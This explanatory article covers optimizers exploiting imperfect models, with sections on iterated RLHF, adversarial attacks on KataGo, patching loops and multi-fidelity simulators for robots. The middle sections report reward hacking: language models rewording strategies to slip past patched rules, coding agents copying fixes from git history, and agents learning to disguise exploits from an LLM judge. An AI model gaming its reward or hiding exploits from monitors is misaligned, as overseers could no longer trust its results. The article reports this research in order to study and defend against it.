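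Someone who optimizes in a model can lose far more than $\varepsilon$ even if the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable. Suppose the model rates plan C 0.1 points above plan D, but D is really 50 points better. This pair does not make the model 1-exploitable, because the model rates C less than 1 point higher. The optimizer still picks C and loses 50 points. Staying within the safe horizon prevents this, because it limits the error in every predicted return to $\varepsilon$, and therefore the loss to $2\varepsilon$.

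A correction loop needs accurate predictions only for the policies that the optimizer chooses, provided it doesn't overlook better policies. If the learner is optimistic and its model class contains the true model, the eluder dimension limits how often its predictions can be wrong by more than a chosen amount. Exploits above a chosen size must therefore run out, even if smaller ones keep appearing.

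If the model class is misspecified, tolerating small exploits may not help. In the A/B example with intermediate predictions, the model predicts about 0.5 for plans that score 0. A team that tolerates a shortfall of 0.4 would never finish patching, while a team that tolerates 0.6 would stop patching but keep losing 0.3 points per round.

The team can recognize this problem by checking whether an exploit is new. In round 3 of the table, the model predicts a return of 1 for a plan that has already returned 0. Before each test, the team should compare the prediction with the recorded results of the same plan or similar ones. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the model has failed to fit the existing data. The remedy is then longer training or a richer model class, because another test of the same plan would only repeat the loss.

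## What has repeated patching achieved in other systems?

The humanoid robot team's seven rounds of patching are a long history for a learned world model, but researchers have kept fuller records for other targets that an optimizer can exploit, including reward models, Go programs, written rules and the tests that grade programming tasks. Most of these targets don't predict the results of actions, but people patch them in a similar loop, and the records give some idea of how hard it was to find the next exploit after each patch.

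### Retraining a learned judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem researchers call over-optimization. In iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the newly trained language model, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons and use it to train the language model again.

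Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop, each adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions. To measure the true quality of the answers, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the smaller of the reward models they patched. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

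In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance if the language model restarted from its original state each round. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round in every version of the loop.

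Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. By the fourth round, however, this meant using four times as much data as training only on the latest comparisons, and more data reduces over-optimization anyway. A fairer test compares the first round with a fourth round that uses only the latest 1,000 comparisons, because both use the same amount of data. The fourth-round version avoided the collapse. This suggests that data from the optimizer's own behaviour help here too, as Ross and Bagnell's theory predicts for world models. Averaging the reward models from all rounds, which might have made retraining on old data unnecessary, did about as well as using the latest one.

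The starting point of the language model in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, the language model over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had new data. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A patch removes the reward for an exploit, but a model that has already specialized in the exploit may no longer explore enough to learn anything else.

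These are small models, and the judge is simulated, so its judgments don't vary with fatigue or changes of opinion as a human's can. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the remaining over-optimization would eventually disappear.

### Nine rounds against a Go program

Go programs have a longer record of repeated patching. In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker leaves a small group of stones inside a ring of KataGo's stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't respond in time, although an amateur could prevent the loss by capturing the small group first.

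In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-written positions of this kind as starting points for a small share of its training games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this worked by training new attackers against later versions. The table gives win rates when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, and the total compute used to train the attacker as a share of KataGo's. The first two rows come from the earlier research.

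| KataGo version | Time spent on patching | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The patches did stop the attacks they targeted. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the attacker that had won 65% of games. That attacker then won 3% of its games against the May version. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). This produced the attacker in the last row, which uses a larger ring. Training the first attacker from scratch had taken 2,223 GPU-days, so someone who already had an old attacker needed relatively little compute to find the next exploit.

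The same study ran nine rounds of patching of its own. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The attacker then trained against the patched KataGo. The patched KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, and it still beat the earlier ones. Over the nine rounds, patching took 282 GPU-days and searching for new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

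The final program was still vulnerable. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 search steps. Two more attackers, trained separately from the loop, won 81% and 91% at 512 steps, using 5% and 9% as much computing as the program's training. One of them reached a 60% win rate at 256 steps with less computing than the original attacker had needed against the unpatched program. But that attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, so patching made the program harder to beat when it had time to search. Patching also weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat, and the unpatched program won 66% of games against it.

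All nine attackers in the loop and both separate attackers captured rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick with the same defence, but the network apparently learned each variant without learning what they had in common.

The weakness isn't limited to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a different design, a vision transformer, and a ring attacker beat it in 78% of games. Another group's hybrid of the two designs, from the same year, was more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions. All these win rates are now dated, because KataGo's developer began releasing larger networks in May 2024 and the study didn't test them.

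### Rules that can be reworded

Written rules can be patched without any training, by adding another rule. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) turned regulations and contracts into 72 simulated environments, 32 of which used real rules from before known loopholes were closed. They trained a language model to write strategies that scored well in these environments. After each round, the system turned every successful loophole strategy into a new written rule, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing.

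In five of the environments, they continued for 100 rounds.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The scores usually peaked well before the end, which suggests that the patches closed the loopholes that raised scores the most. But the model kept finding new ones, often by rewording a strategy to comply with the latest patch while still working the same way. According to Liu and colleagues, many patches restricted the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. The simulator that calculated the scores also never changed, so the underlying trick still raised the score of any strategy that got past the written rules.

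In one example from the airline environment, travellers can sometimes save money by buying a ticket to a more distant city and leaving the plane at a stopover. One of the real amendments that the researchers used as an answer key requires checked bags to go to the ticket's final destination. The model's strategy was to take only carry-on luggage.

People wrote that amendment, so language models aren't alone in producing shallow patches. Some of the automatic patches were as good as real reforms. The first one in the pharmaceutical environment matched a 2003 US law that allows only one 30-month delay per generic drug application. The study didn't compare the automatic patches with patches written by human experts, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done better over 100 rounds. The counts in the table are approximate because the study relied on a language model to simulate the consequences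 and recognize the loopholes. In 93 of 100 cases, people agreed with how the model matched strategies to known loopholes.

### Removing what an exploit needs

Patches work better when they remove something that every variant of an exploit needs. Several examples come from coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They train on tasks such as fixing a bug in an existing software project, and earn a reward if the result passes tests. Many software projects come with a git history, a record of every past change, which may contain the correct fix. *LEGO-RL* (2026) and similar research projects found agents copying from this history instead of solving the task. *LEGO-RL* reports rates of 4.6% to 20.5% before its developers intervened.

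*AuraForge* (2026) first hid only the changes that contained the solution. Agents went on exploiting the rest of the version history, because a feature usually develops over many changes by different people. *AuraForge* then deleted the whole history and gave each project a single starting version. Deleting the history does not block other routes to the solution. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents also downloaded the original source code from the internet, which required a separate fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a dedicated agent to look for weaknesses, and the agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

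*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repaired tasks while an agent was training on them. The study used 256 projects in eight groups of 32, each group with its own kind of weakness. When a program passed the tests in a suspicious way, the agent kept its reward, but a second language model proposed a repair to the task. The system accepted the repair only if the task description and existing tests remained intact, the exploit failed and known good solutions still passed. It could then apply the same repair to similar projects.

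The table compares this with other responses to the same automatic checks over 160 training steps. The last column gives the share of new, unpatched tasks that the agent truly solved in at least one of eight attempts. Before this training, this share was 24.2%.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploits among all training attempts | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.62% | 21.7% |
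| Withhold the reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the attempt in training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair the task and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Withholding the reward also stopped nearly all the exploits, so the main advantage of repairs was that the agent learned more. Removing tasks failed because the checks eventually flagged 251 of the 256 projects, leaving the agent with five. The results depended heavily on the quality of the checks. When a language model judged the agent's reasoning and code instead, and flagged attempts lost their reward, the agent learned to disguise its exploits. The judge soon caught fewer than 1% of them, and the exploit rate rose to 39.55%.

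The near-zero rates partly reflect the experiment's design. Lu and colleagues grouped projects that shared a weakness, which makes it easy to reuse a repair. They also appear to have run training only once per method. In another group of 32 projects, the only weakness was that the tests covered just two or three cases each. Adding tests there cut exploits to about a tenth, a much smaller reduction. Each new test rules out some wrong programs, but no single deletion would fix the weakness. Such gaps in tests are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a real training set and found that 19.4% passed their tests with a fix that behaved differently from the correct one.

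In the Go study, a patch eliminated an exploit only when it removed the incentive completely. During training, one attacker learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues changed the scoring so that such games counted as losses worth −1, which lowered their share from 59% to 22%. An ordinary defeat could be worth as little as −1.35, so stalling could still be better than losing badly. When they lowered the value to −1.6, the share fell to zero. They didn't have to identify the different ways of stalling, because any game that reached the limit now scored worse than an ordinary defeat.

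In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in a physics engine, and some gained speed by twitching small body parts very fast. Fast motion increased the engine's numerical errors, which gave the creatures free energy. After Sims fixed the engine, later creatures had to move in other ways.

Attackers can also exploit the patch itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents attacked and defended the software of simulated robots for eight generations. In the fifth and sixth, the attacker began to target the new defence. The result comes from a single run per robot, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

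### Which lessons apply to transition models?

Of these cases, only Sims's engine is a transition model, and he could correct its equations directly because people had written them. A learned world model is more like KataGo. Developers usually patch such a model with examples, and it may learn the examples without the general principle.

The humanoid team could instead build in a rule that an object at rest stays put until something touches it. This would remove both exploits the team described, whatever the box looks like, but it would also make the model wrong about a box on a tilting table. Programmers can delete a git history because they decide what a task contains, whereas a rule in a transition model has to match reality. Lu and colleagues' acceptance test for repairs is easier to transfer. After each refit, a team can apply it to recorded failures and successes, such as Guo and colleagues'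 clips.

Past results also favor keeping old data. KataGo's nine patched versions, which retained training data from all earlier rounds, kept beating the old attackers, and reward models did best when trained on comparisons from every round. A team with a world model should probably also restart its optimizer after a patch, at least in some runs, in case the old policy has become too specialized to recover. In Go, attackers trained outside the loop exposed weaknesses that the old attackers no longer could. But the attacker with nine rounds of experience was much stronger against deep search than either of them, so testing with both kinds makes sense.

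The attackers' win rates in Go don't transfer directly to planners that exploit world models. An outside attacker can search indefinitely, while a team running a correction loop can limit how far its own optimizer searches. On the other hand, many planners can follow the world model's gradients, an advantage over the Go attackers, who could only query KataGo's network.

Exploits are also harder to confirm in a robot's world model than in these other systems. In Go, the search for attacks took most of the computing, but every game gave an exact result with little computation. An optimizer can search a world model just as freely, but it finds only candidate exploits. Someone usually has to run the robot's plan, or trust another simulator, to find out whether it is an exploit. By contrast, a person can judge a language model's answer without anyone acting on it, and a programmer can rerun a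 faulty program in isolation.

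## Can a better simulator check a plan before reality does?

Engineers often try a suspicious plan in a more accurate simulator before running it on a robot. If they have several simulators, they can arrange them in a ladder, from the fastest and crudest to the slowest and most accurate, with reality at the top.

1. Search the cheapest simulator for plans with a high predicted return.
2. Run the best of these plans in the next simulator and compare the two predictions.
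3. Add the failed runs to the cheap simulator's training data, refit it and search again.
4. Pass the successful plans up to the next level. Only plans that succeed in every simulator go on to real trials.

Suppose the simulator that uses the least compute selects 1,000 plans, 200 of which are exploits, and two more simulators each catch 90% of exploits. If these two miss exploits independently, the first leaves 20 and the second leaves 2. If they also reject no good plans, the share of exploits falls from 20% to about 0.25% before anyone runs a plan on a robot.

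### A learner that moves up and down the ladder

Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, automated the choice of level. Each level has its own learner, similar to R-max. Two kinds of information pass between the levels:

- Predicted values go up. Where R-max would give an unknown state-action pair the highest possible value, a learner above the lowest level uses the value from one level below, plus a margin $\beta$. A manoeuvre that does badly even in the crude simulator may therefore never need a real trial.
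- Observations go down. Once a pair is known at a higher level, its measured rewards and transitions replace those of the simulators below.

The learner moves up after a certain number of consecutive steps through known pairs. The theorem's formula gives about 190 steps for rewards of up to 1, a discount of 0.95, three levels and a permitted loss of 0.1 in a return of up to 20. The learner moves down when it has learned something new at the current level and its next action is still unknown one level below. For example, if the real car spins out on a tight bend, the learner can return to the simulator, plan with the spin-out in its model and look for another way round. In the experiments, it moved down only after several such unknown actions.

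The method assumes that no simulator undervalues a state-action pair by more than $\beta$ compared with the next level up. Simulators can overvalue pairs by any amount. Cutler and colleagues consider overvaluation common, because crude simulators often model every manoeuvre as going perfectly. If the assumption holds, the optimism argument applies at each level. A larger underestimate could permanently prevent the method from finding the best policy. The commuter's app undervalued the ring road by 5 points, so $\beta$ would have to be at least 5.

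Under these assumptions, the learner very probably never tries an action at a higher level if a lower level has already shown that action to be worse than the best policy. Every action it takes in the real world is either nearly optimal or leads to something it still has to learn. With $D$ levels and $N$ parameters to learn, it changes level at most $D + 2DN$ times, or 603 times for three levels and 100 parameters. The total number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

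Cutler and colleagues illustrated the benefit of moving down with a problem that has five levers. The crude simulator values the first four at 0.8. The better simulator values the first two at 0.8 and the next two at 0.6. In reality, the first two yield only 0.4 and the next two yield 0.6, so both simulators favour exploits. The learner needs 20 tries to measure a lever.

| Method | Tries in the crude simulator | Tries in the better simulator | Real tries |
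|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up and down | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Moves up only | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Uses no simulator | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In another test, the learner had to find its way around a puddle, but the middle simulator left a gap where the puddle should have been worst. A learner that only moved up through the levels took almost as long to find the best route reliably as one without simulators, because it had to explore nearly the whole puddle at the top level. The learner that moved both up and down needed fewer than half as many top-level steps.

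The physical test used a small radio-controlled car, which had to complete laps as fast as possible. The crude simulator assumed that the car followed the chosen path exactly. The better one included wheel slip but became inaccurate above about 2 metres per second. In the first experiment, the learner chose one of 125 combinations of turning radius and speeds. Without simulators, it would have needed at least 250 real runs, two per combination. Both ladder methods found the best combination within 60 real runs, and the method that moved in both directions needed fewer than half as many as the other. In a second experiment, the learner chose a new radius and speed for every segment of the track, and moving in both directions cut the number of real steps by 35%. The crude simulator ruled out policies that were too slow, and the better one ruled out those that took bends too fast. These figures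 are averages of only three learning runs.

The car's learner stored every state-action pair separately, so a spin-out on one bend did not correct the prediction for a slightly different one. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar, 2017) used a model that generalizes between similar pairs, and needed even fewer real samples. Its learner changes fidelity level based on the model's uncertainty, so it could move up too early if the model is wrong but has low uncertainty, as the small model in the humanoid experiment did.

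Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, present a method that chooses the simulator expected to give the most information, per unit of budget, about which of several policies is best. They prove that the average regret per unit of budget tends to zero. Although the method is meant for learners that cannot act in the real environment, the proof assumes that the best simulator matches that environment exactly. The proof therefore gives no protection against exploits of the best simulator's errors.

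### A simulator with the reward reversed

A ladder relies on simulators that need little compute to choose which plans to test. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) uses such a simulator only to reduce the noise in real measurements.

Their method improves a policy in small steps. Each real run gives an estimate of how to change the policy, but with few runs, luck can dominate the average. The researchers therefore pair each real run with a simulated one that has the same starting state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. If the simulated twin does unusually well for that simulator, the real run was probably lucky too, and the method corrects for this:

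$$Z = X_{\text{real}} + c\,(X_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}).$$

$X_{\text{real}}$ is a number calculated from the real run, $X_{\text{sim}}$ is the same number for its twin, and $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is the average over many other simulated runs. Suppose the real run gives 50, its twin gives 70 and the simulator's average is 60. With $c = -0.8$, the corrected value is 42.

For any fixed $c$, the correction averages to zero, so a wrong simulator doesn't bias the estimate. With the best $c$, the variance shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is like having about five times as many real runs, while a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%.

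Since only the square of the correlation matters, a simulator that is systematically wrong can be as useful as one that is right. Liu and colleagues tested this on the one-legged Hopper by giving the simulator the negative of the true reward. A policy trained only in this simulator learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. Combining the simulator with the few real runs did substantially better than training on the real runs alone. A ladder would have failed because its first level would have rejected the good policies.

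In these experiments, "reality" was a simulator with different gravity or friction. Each policy update used 100 steps from it and up to 100 times as many from the simulator that approximated it. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, the method beat training on "real" data alone in all eight settings with mild to moderate differences between the simulators, which no competing method did. When gravity or friction differed by a factor of five, the correlation and the benefit both nearly vanished.

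Liu and colleagues also counted how often, across 39 settings, a method's median final return was less than half the return from using real data alone. This happened twice with their method and 13 times with training only in the low-fidelity simulator. Two methods that adjust the simulated rewards for the mismatch failed this way 12 and 4 times, although they sometimes achieved higher returns when the simulated data were helpful.

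*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the approach on a physical Franka arm that had to pick up a cube. The starting policy succeeded almost every time in simulation but in only 40.0% of real attempts. After 320 real training episodes, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of real attempts, compared with 55.0% for training on the same number of real episodes alone. Each method had three training runs. The worst run with the simulator reached 90%, and the best without it reached 70%. During training, the policy's success rate in simulation fell towards its real success rate, as one would expect if the policy stopped using behaviours that worked only in the simulator.

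The correction can also increase the variance, because the estimate of $c$ is unreliable when there are few real runs. In versions without a check for this, the variance sometimes rose more than a thousandfold. To keep the twins similar, Liu and colleagues repeatedly reset the simulated runs to recorded real states, which can bias the result. The guarantee of an unbiased result therefore doesn't fully apply to the version that ran on the arm.

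The method makes learning less vulnerable to the simulator's errors, but it doesn't check a policy before the robot runs it. Every update needs new runs of the current policy on the real robot, however bad that policy is.

### How far to follow a cheap model

Engineers who design aircraft wings have a similar problem. A detailed airflow simulation may take hours, so they search for better designs using a fast approximation, called a surrogate. To decide how far to trust the surrogate, they can use a ratio test from trust-region methods, a family of optimization algorithms.

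Let $f(x)$ be the performance of design $x$ in the detailed simulation and $m(x)$ its performance in the surrogate. The optimizer may change the design by at most a distance $\Delta$. It finds the most promising change $s$ within this limit, runs the detailed simulation once on the new design and calculates

$$R = \frac{f(x+s)-f(x)}{m(x+s)-m(x)},$$

the actual improvement divided by the predicted one. The table shows a typical set of rules for a predicted improvement of 10 points.

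| Actual improvement | Ratio | Design | Limit $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | Keep the new one | Double it |
| 5 | 0.5 | Keep the new one | Leave it |
| 1 | 0.1 | Keep the new one | Halve it |
| −4 | −0.4 | Return to the old one | Halve it |

The convergence guarantee requires the surrogate to match the detailed simulation's value and slope at the current design. Engineers can ensure this by adding a linear correction to the surrogate after each accepted change. For smooth functions, the surrogate's error is then at most $\kappa\Delta^2$ for some constant $\kappa$, while the predicted improvement shrinks only in proportion to $\Delta$. If the slope is $g$ and the predicted improvement is at least $g\Delta/2$, then

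$$|R-1| \le \frac{2\kappa\Delta}{g}.$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 10, $g$ is 1 and $\Delta$ starts at 1. The bound on $|R-1|$ is then 20, so the first change could be an exploit. After $\Delta$ is halved seven times, the bound is 0.16, so the actual improvement must be at least 84% of the predicted one. An exploit can waste a few detailed simulations, but the algorithm rejects any change that makes the design worse. It also can't get stuck while the slope is clearly above zero. If performance and curvature are also bounded, the slope tends to zero from any starting design, which usually means the design approaches a local maximum.

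Natalia Alexandrov and colleagues adapted this framework to engineering simulations in 1998. Its guarantee applies only to the detailed simulation, not to the finished wing. The framework is harder to apply to robots because contact makes the return change abruptly and random variation makes improvement harder to measure.

### False minima in materials science

Materials scientists routinely use a ladder with two levels. They look for new materials by searching for low-energy arrangements of atoms, because atoms tend to settle into them. Quantum-mechanical calculations can predict the energy of an arrangement, but they take too long for a search through millions of candidates. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on such calculations to predict the energy much faster.

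The search also finds the potential's errors. For example, the potential may predict a very low energy for atoms packed impossibly close together, because its training data contained nothing like that. Researchers use quantum mechanics to recompute the energies of the structures the search finds, add the results to the training data, refit the potential and search again. Volker Deringer, Chris Pickard and Gábor Csányi built a potential for boron this way in 2018, starting from random arrangements of atoms.

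This loop has advantages over one that needs a robot. Checking an exploit takes only computation and puts nothing at risk. Each calculation also gives the force on every atom, so a false structure with 20 atoms provides one energy and 60 force components for training. Many potentials calculate energy by adding up contributions from each atom's surroundings, so training on a small structure carries over to larger ones.

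But the quantum-mechanical calculations are approximations too. Some widely used versions leave out most of the weak attraction that holds the layers of graphite together. A potential trained on them has the same error, so recomputing its structures with the same method won't reveal it.

### Checking robot policies in generated video

A video world model can also serve as the better simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved. The team ran eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and in reality. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. Including the further tests described below, the study ran more than 1,600 real trials.

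Veo ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success most, the background less and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only four kinds of change. *WorldEval* (2025) also reports a strong correlation, for a video model trained on 1,400 real recordings and checked against more than 1,000 real trials.

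These results support using video models to choose between policies, but they are weaker evidence that the models can catch exploits. The policies in the Veo study had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, so their training had not favoured policies that exploit Veo's errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that exploits an artefact. To catch an exploit, the generated run must end in the same success or failure as the real one, which another survey, *No Free Checker* (2026), calls outcome preservation. Guo and colleagues' world model often failed this test before they updated it with the policy's own runs.

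The DeepMind team also used Veo to look for unsafe behaviour, because setting up hazards around a real robot can endanger people and equipment. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) had already predicted failures without hardware by editing the robot's camera images. The DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards such as a sharp knife or a full glass, and kept those in which the danger depended on both the scene and the request. For example, a request to pick up "the bottle" can be dangerous when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, since a separate filter could block them.

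Some policies behaved unsafely in these generated scenes, and the team reproduced some of this behavior on the real robot. This shows that a video model can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt, but not how many it misses. To estimate that, testers would have to run policies in real scenes where the model predicted no harm.

### Exploits that every simulator misses

In the ladder with 1,000 plans, two checks reduced 200 exploits to 2 because each simulator caught most of what the previous one had missed. Suppose instead that 15 of the 200 rely on an effect that every simulator omits, such as a battery that weakens as it drains. The first check can still catch 180 exploits, but 15 of the remaining 20 depend on the battery. The second check can catch at most the other 5, so at least 15 survive, even if the team adds more simulators that omit the same effect. Exploits then make up at least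 1.8% of the surviving plans, instead of 0.25%.

The simulators' results don't reveal the problem. With independent misses, the second simulator rejects 18 of the 820 plans it receives. With the shared omission, it rejects at most 5, so the plans look safer even though they are more dangerous.

Retraining can make this worse. Adding the failures to the low-compute simulator's training data makes it more like the simulators that check its plans, including in what they omit. Later searches should find fewer exploits that the checks would catch, while those that work in all the simulators remain. These may also rank near the top because their predicted returns are inflated, so a team that tries only its highest-ranked plans could find that far more than 1.8% of them are exploits.

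Simulators of different kinds are less likely to share an error. The humanoid team's video model showed a box drifting into a robot's hand without contact, which won't happen in a physics engine. A video model trained on real recordings may reproduce effects that are missing from the engine's equations. Plans on which the two disagree are worth studying more closely, but neither will reproduce an effect that is missing from both the equations and the recordings.

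To find such effects, the team has to run some of the surviving plans in reality. If it picks 100 of the 815 at random, it has about an 86% chance of including at least one of the 15 exploits. One failure may be enough to identify the missing effect and add it to the simulators, as long as the failed trial does no lasting harm.

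## Can real tests be kept safe by starting small?

Plans that pass every simulator still need a real trial, and a failed trial can wreck the machine. Safe exploration means trying to learn about risky actions without running any that could fail badly. It usually begins with actions already known to be safe. The team certifies nearby actions as safe using a limit on how fast outcomes can change with the action, then tests at the edge of the certified range and repeats the process.

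Suppose an engineer runs a machine at setting 10 and measures a safety margin of 1.0, where a margin below zero means damage. The world model predicts a margin of 1.0 at every setting and more output at higher ones, so the optimizer proposes setting 16. The engineer doesn't trust this prediction, but knows from the machine's design that the margin can fall by at most 0.5 per unit, so settings up to 12 must be safe. A test at 12 gives a margin of 0.4, so the next 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 units must also be safe. The table continues the example, assuming that the margin really falls by 0.3 per unit.

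| Test | Setting | Measured margin | Highest certified setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.16 | 13.12 |
| 4 | 13.12 | 0.064 | 13.25 |

The true limit is 13.33. Each test covers 60% of the remaining distance, so the engineer gets close to the limit without crossing it. The second test is enough to expose the exploit, because the model predicted 1.0 at setting 12 and the machine gave 0.4. A straight line refitted to the first two measurements reaches zero at 13.33, so the optimizer drops setting 16 before anyone tries it.

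### SafeOpt

Real measurements are noisy, so a single reading can't certify anything. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt that allows for the noise. It looks for the setting with the highest value of an unknown function $f$, but may only test settings where $f$ is at least some threshold $h$. A Gaussian process supplies a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$ on $f(x)$ in each round $t$. The safe set then grows by the rule

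$$S_t = \bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\big\{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\big\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. In the example, $h$ is 0 and $L$ is 0.5. If the measurement at setting 12 could be wrong by 0.1, the lower bound there is 0.3, and the rule certifies settings only up to 12.6.

SafeOpt tests two kinds of setting within the safe set. Expanders could enlarge the set if their true value is as high as their upper bound. Potential maximizers could be the best setting found so far. In each round, SafeOpt tests the setting of either kind with the widest gap between its bounds. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, a simpler method that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound sometimes got stuck, because it neglected poor settings at the edge of the safe set even when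 better ones lay beyond them. But *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt can waste tests by expanding the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be inferior.

If $f$ is as smooth as the algorithm assumes, then with high probability every test is safe, and after a limited number of rounds SafeOpt finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. But the proof needs bounds so wide that, by the theorem's formula, those for the 100th test must extend more than 360 standard deviations to each side of the estimate, even if the function is very simple and the permitted probability of failure is 5%. With bounds this wide, the safe set would hardly grow, so engineers have to use narrower ones and give up the guarantee.

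Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. The recordings covered 351 electrical stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. Bad configurations are often painful, so the algorithm had to avoid those with weak responses. An optimistic algorithm without safety limits soon chose some of these configurations, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely. In a second test, on film recommendations, SafeOpt very rarely suggested films that the user disliked, but an error like this would be more serious when tuning a helicopter.

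Engineers often don't know $L$. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) therefore modified SafeOpt to work without it, and according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants also leave it out when they compute the safe set. These versions count a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold. They still assume smoothness, but the assumption is now part of the statistical model, where a wrong choice is easier to overlook.

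### Staying able to return

SafeOpt assumes that each test starts afresh. But a robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it, and a harmless action can lead to a place with no way back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone ends the experiment, another policy can bring the robot home with probability at least δ.

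This probability has to account for uncertainty about the model, and averaging the possible models into one can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a robot has jumped down a ledge, and there is a 50% chance that every attempt to climb back will succeed and a 50% chance that every attempt will fail. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get back eventually, when in fact it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

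Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. The stricter condition uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. The method may reject some safe policies, but every policy it accepts meets the original condition.

They tested it in a simulation of a Mars rover on a real height map, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the map's entropy.

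| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

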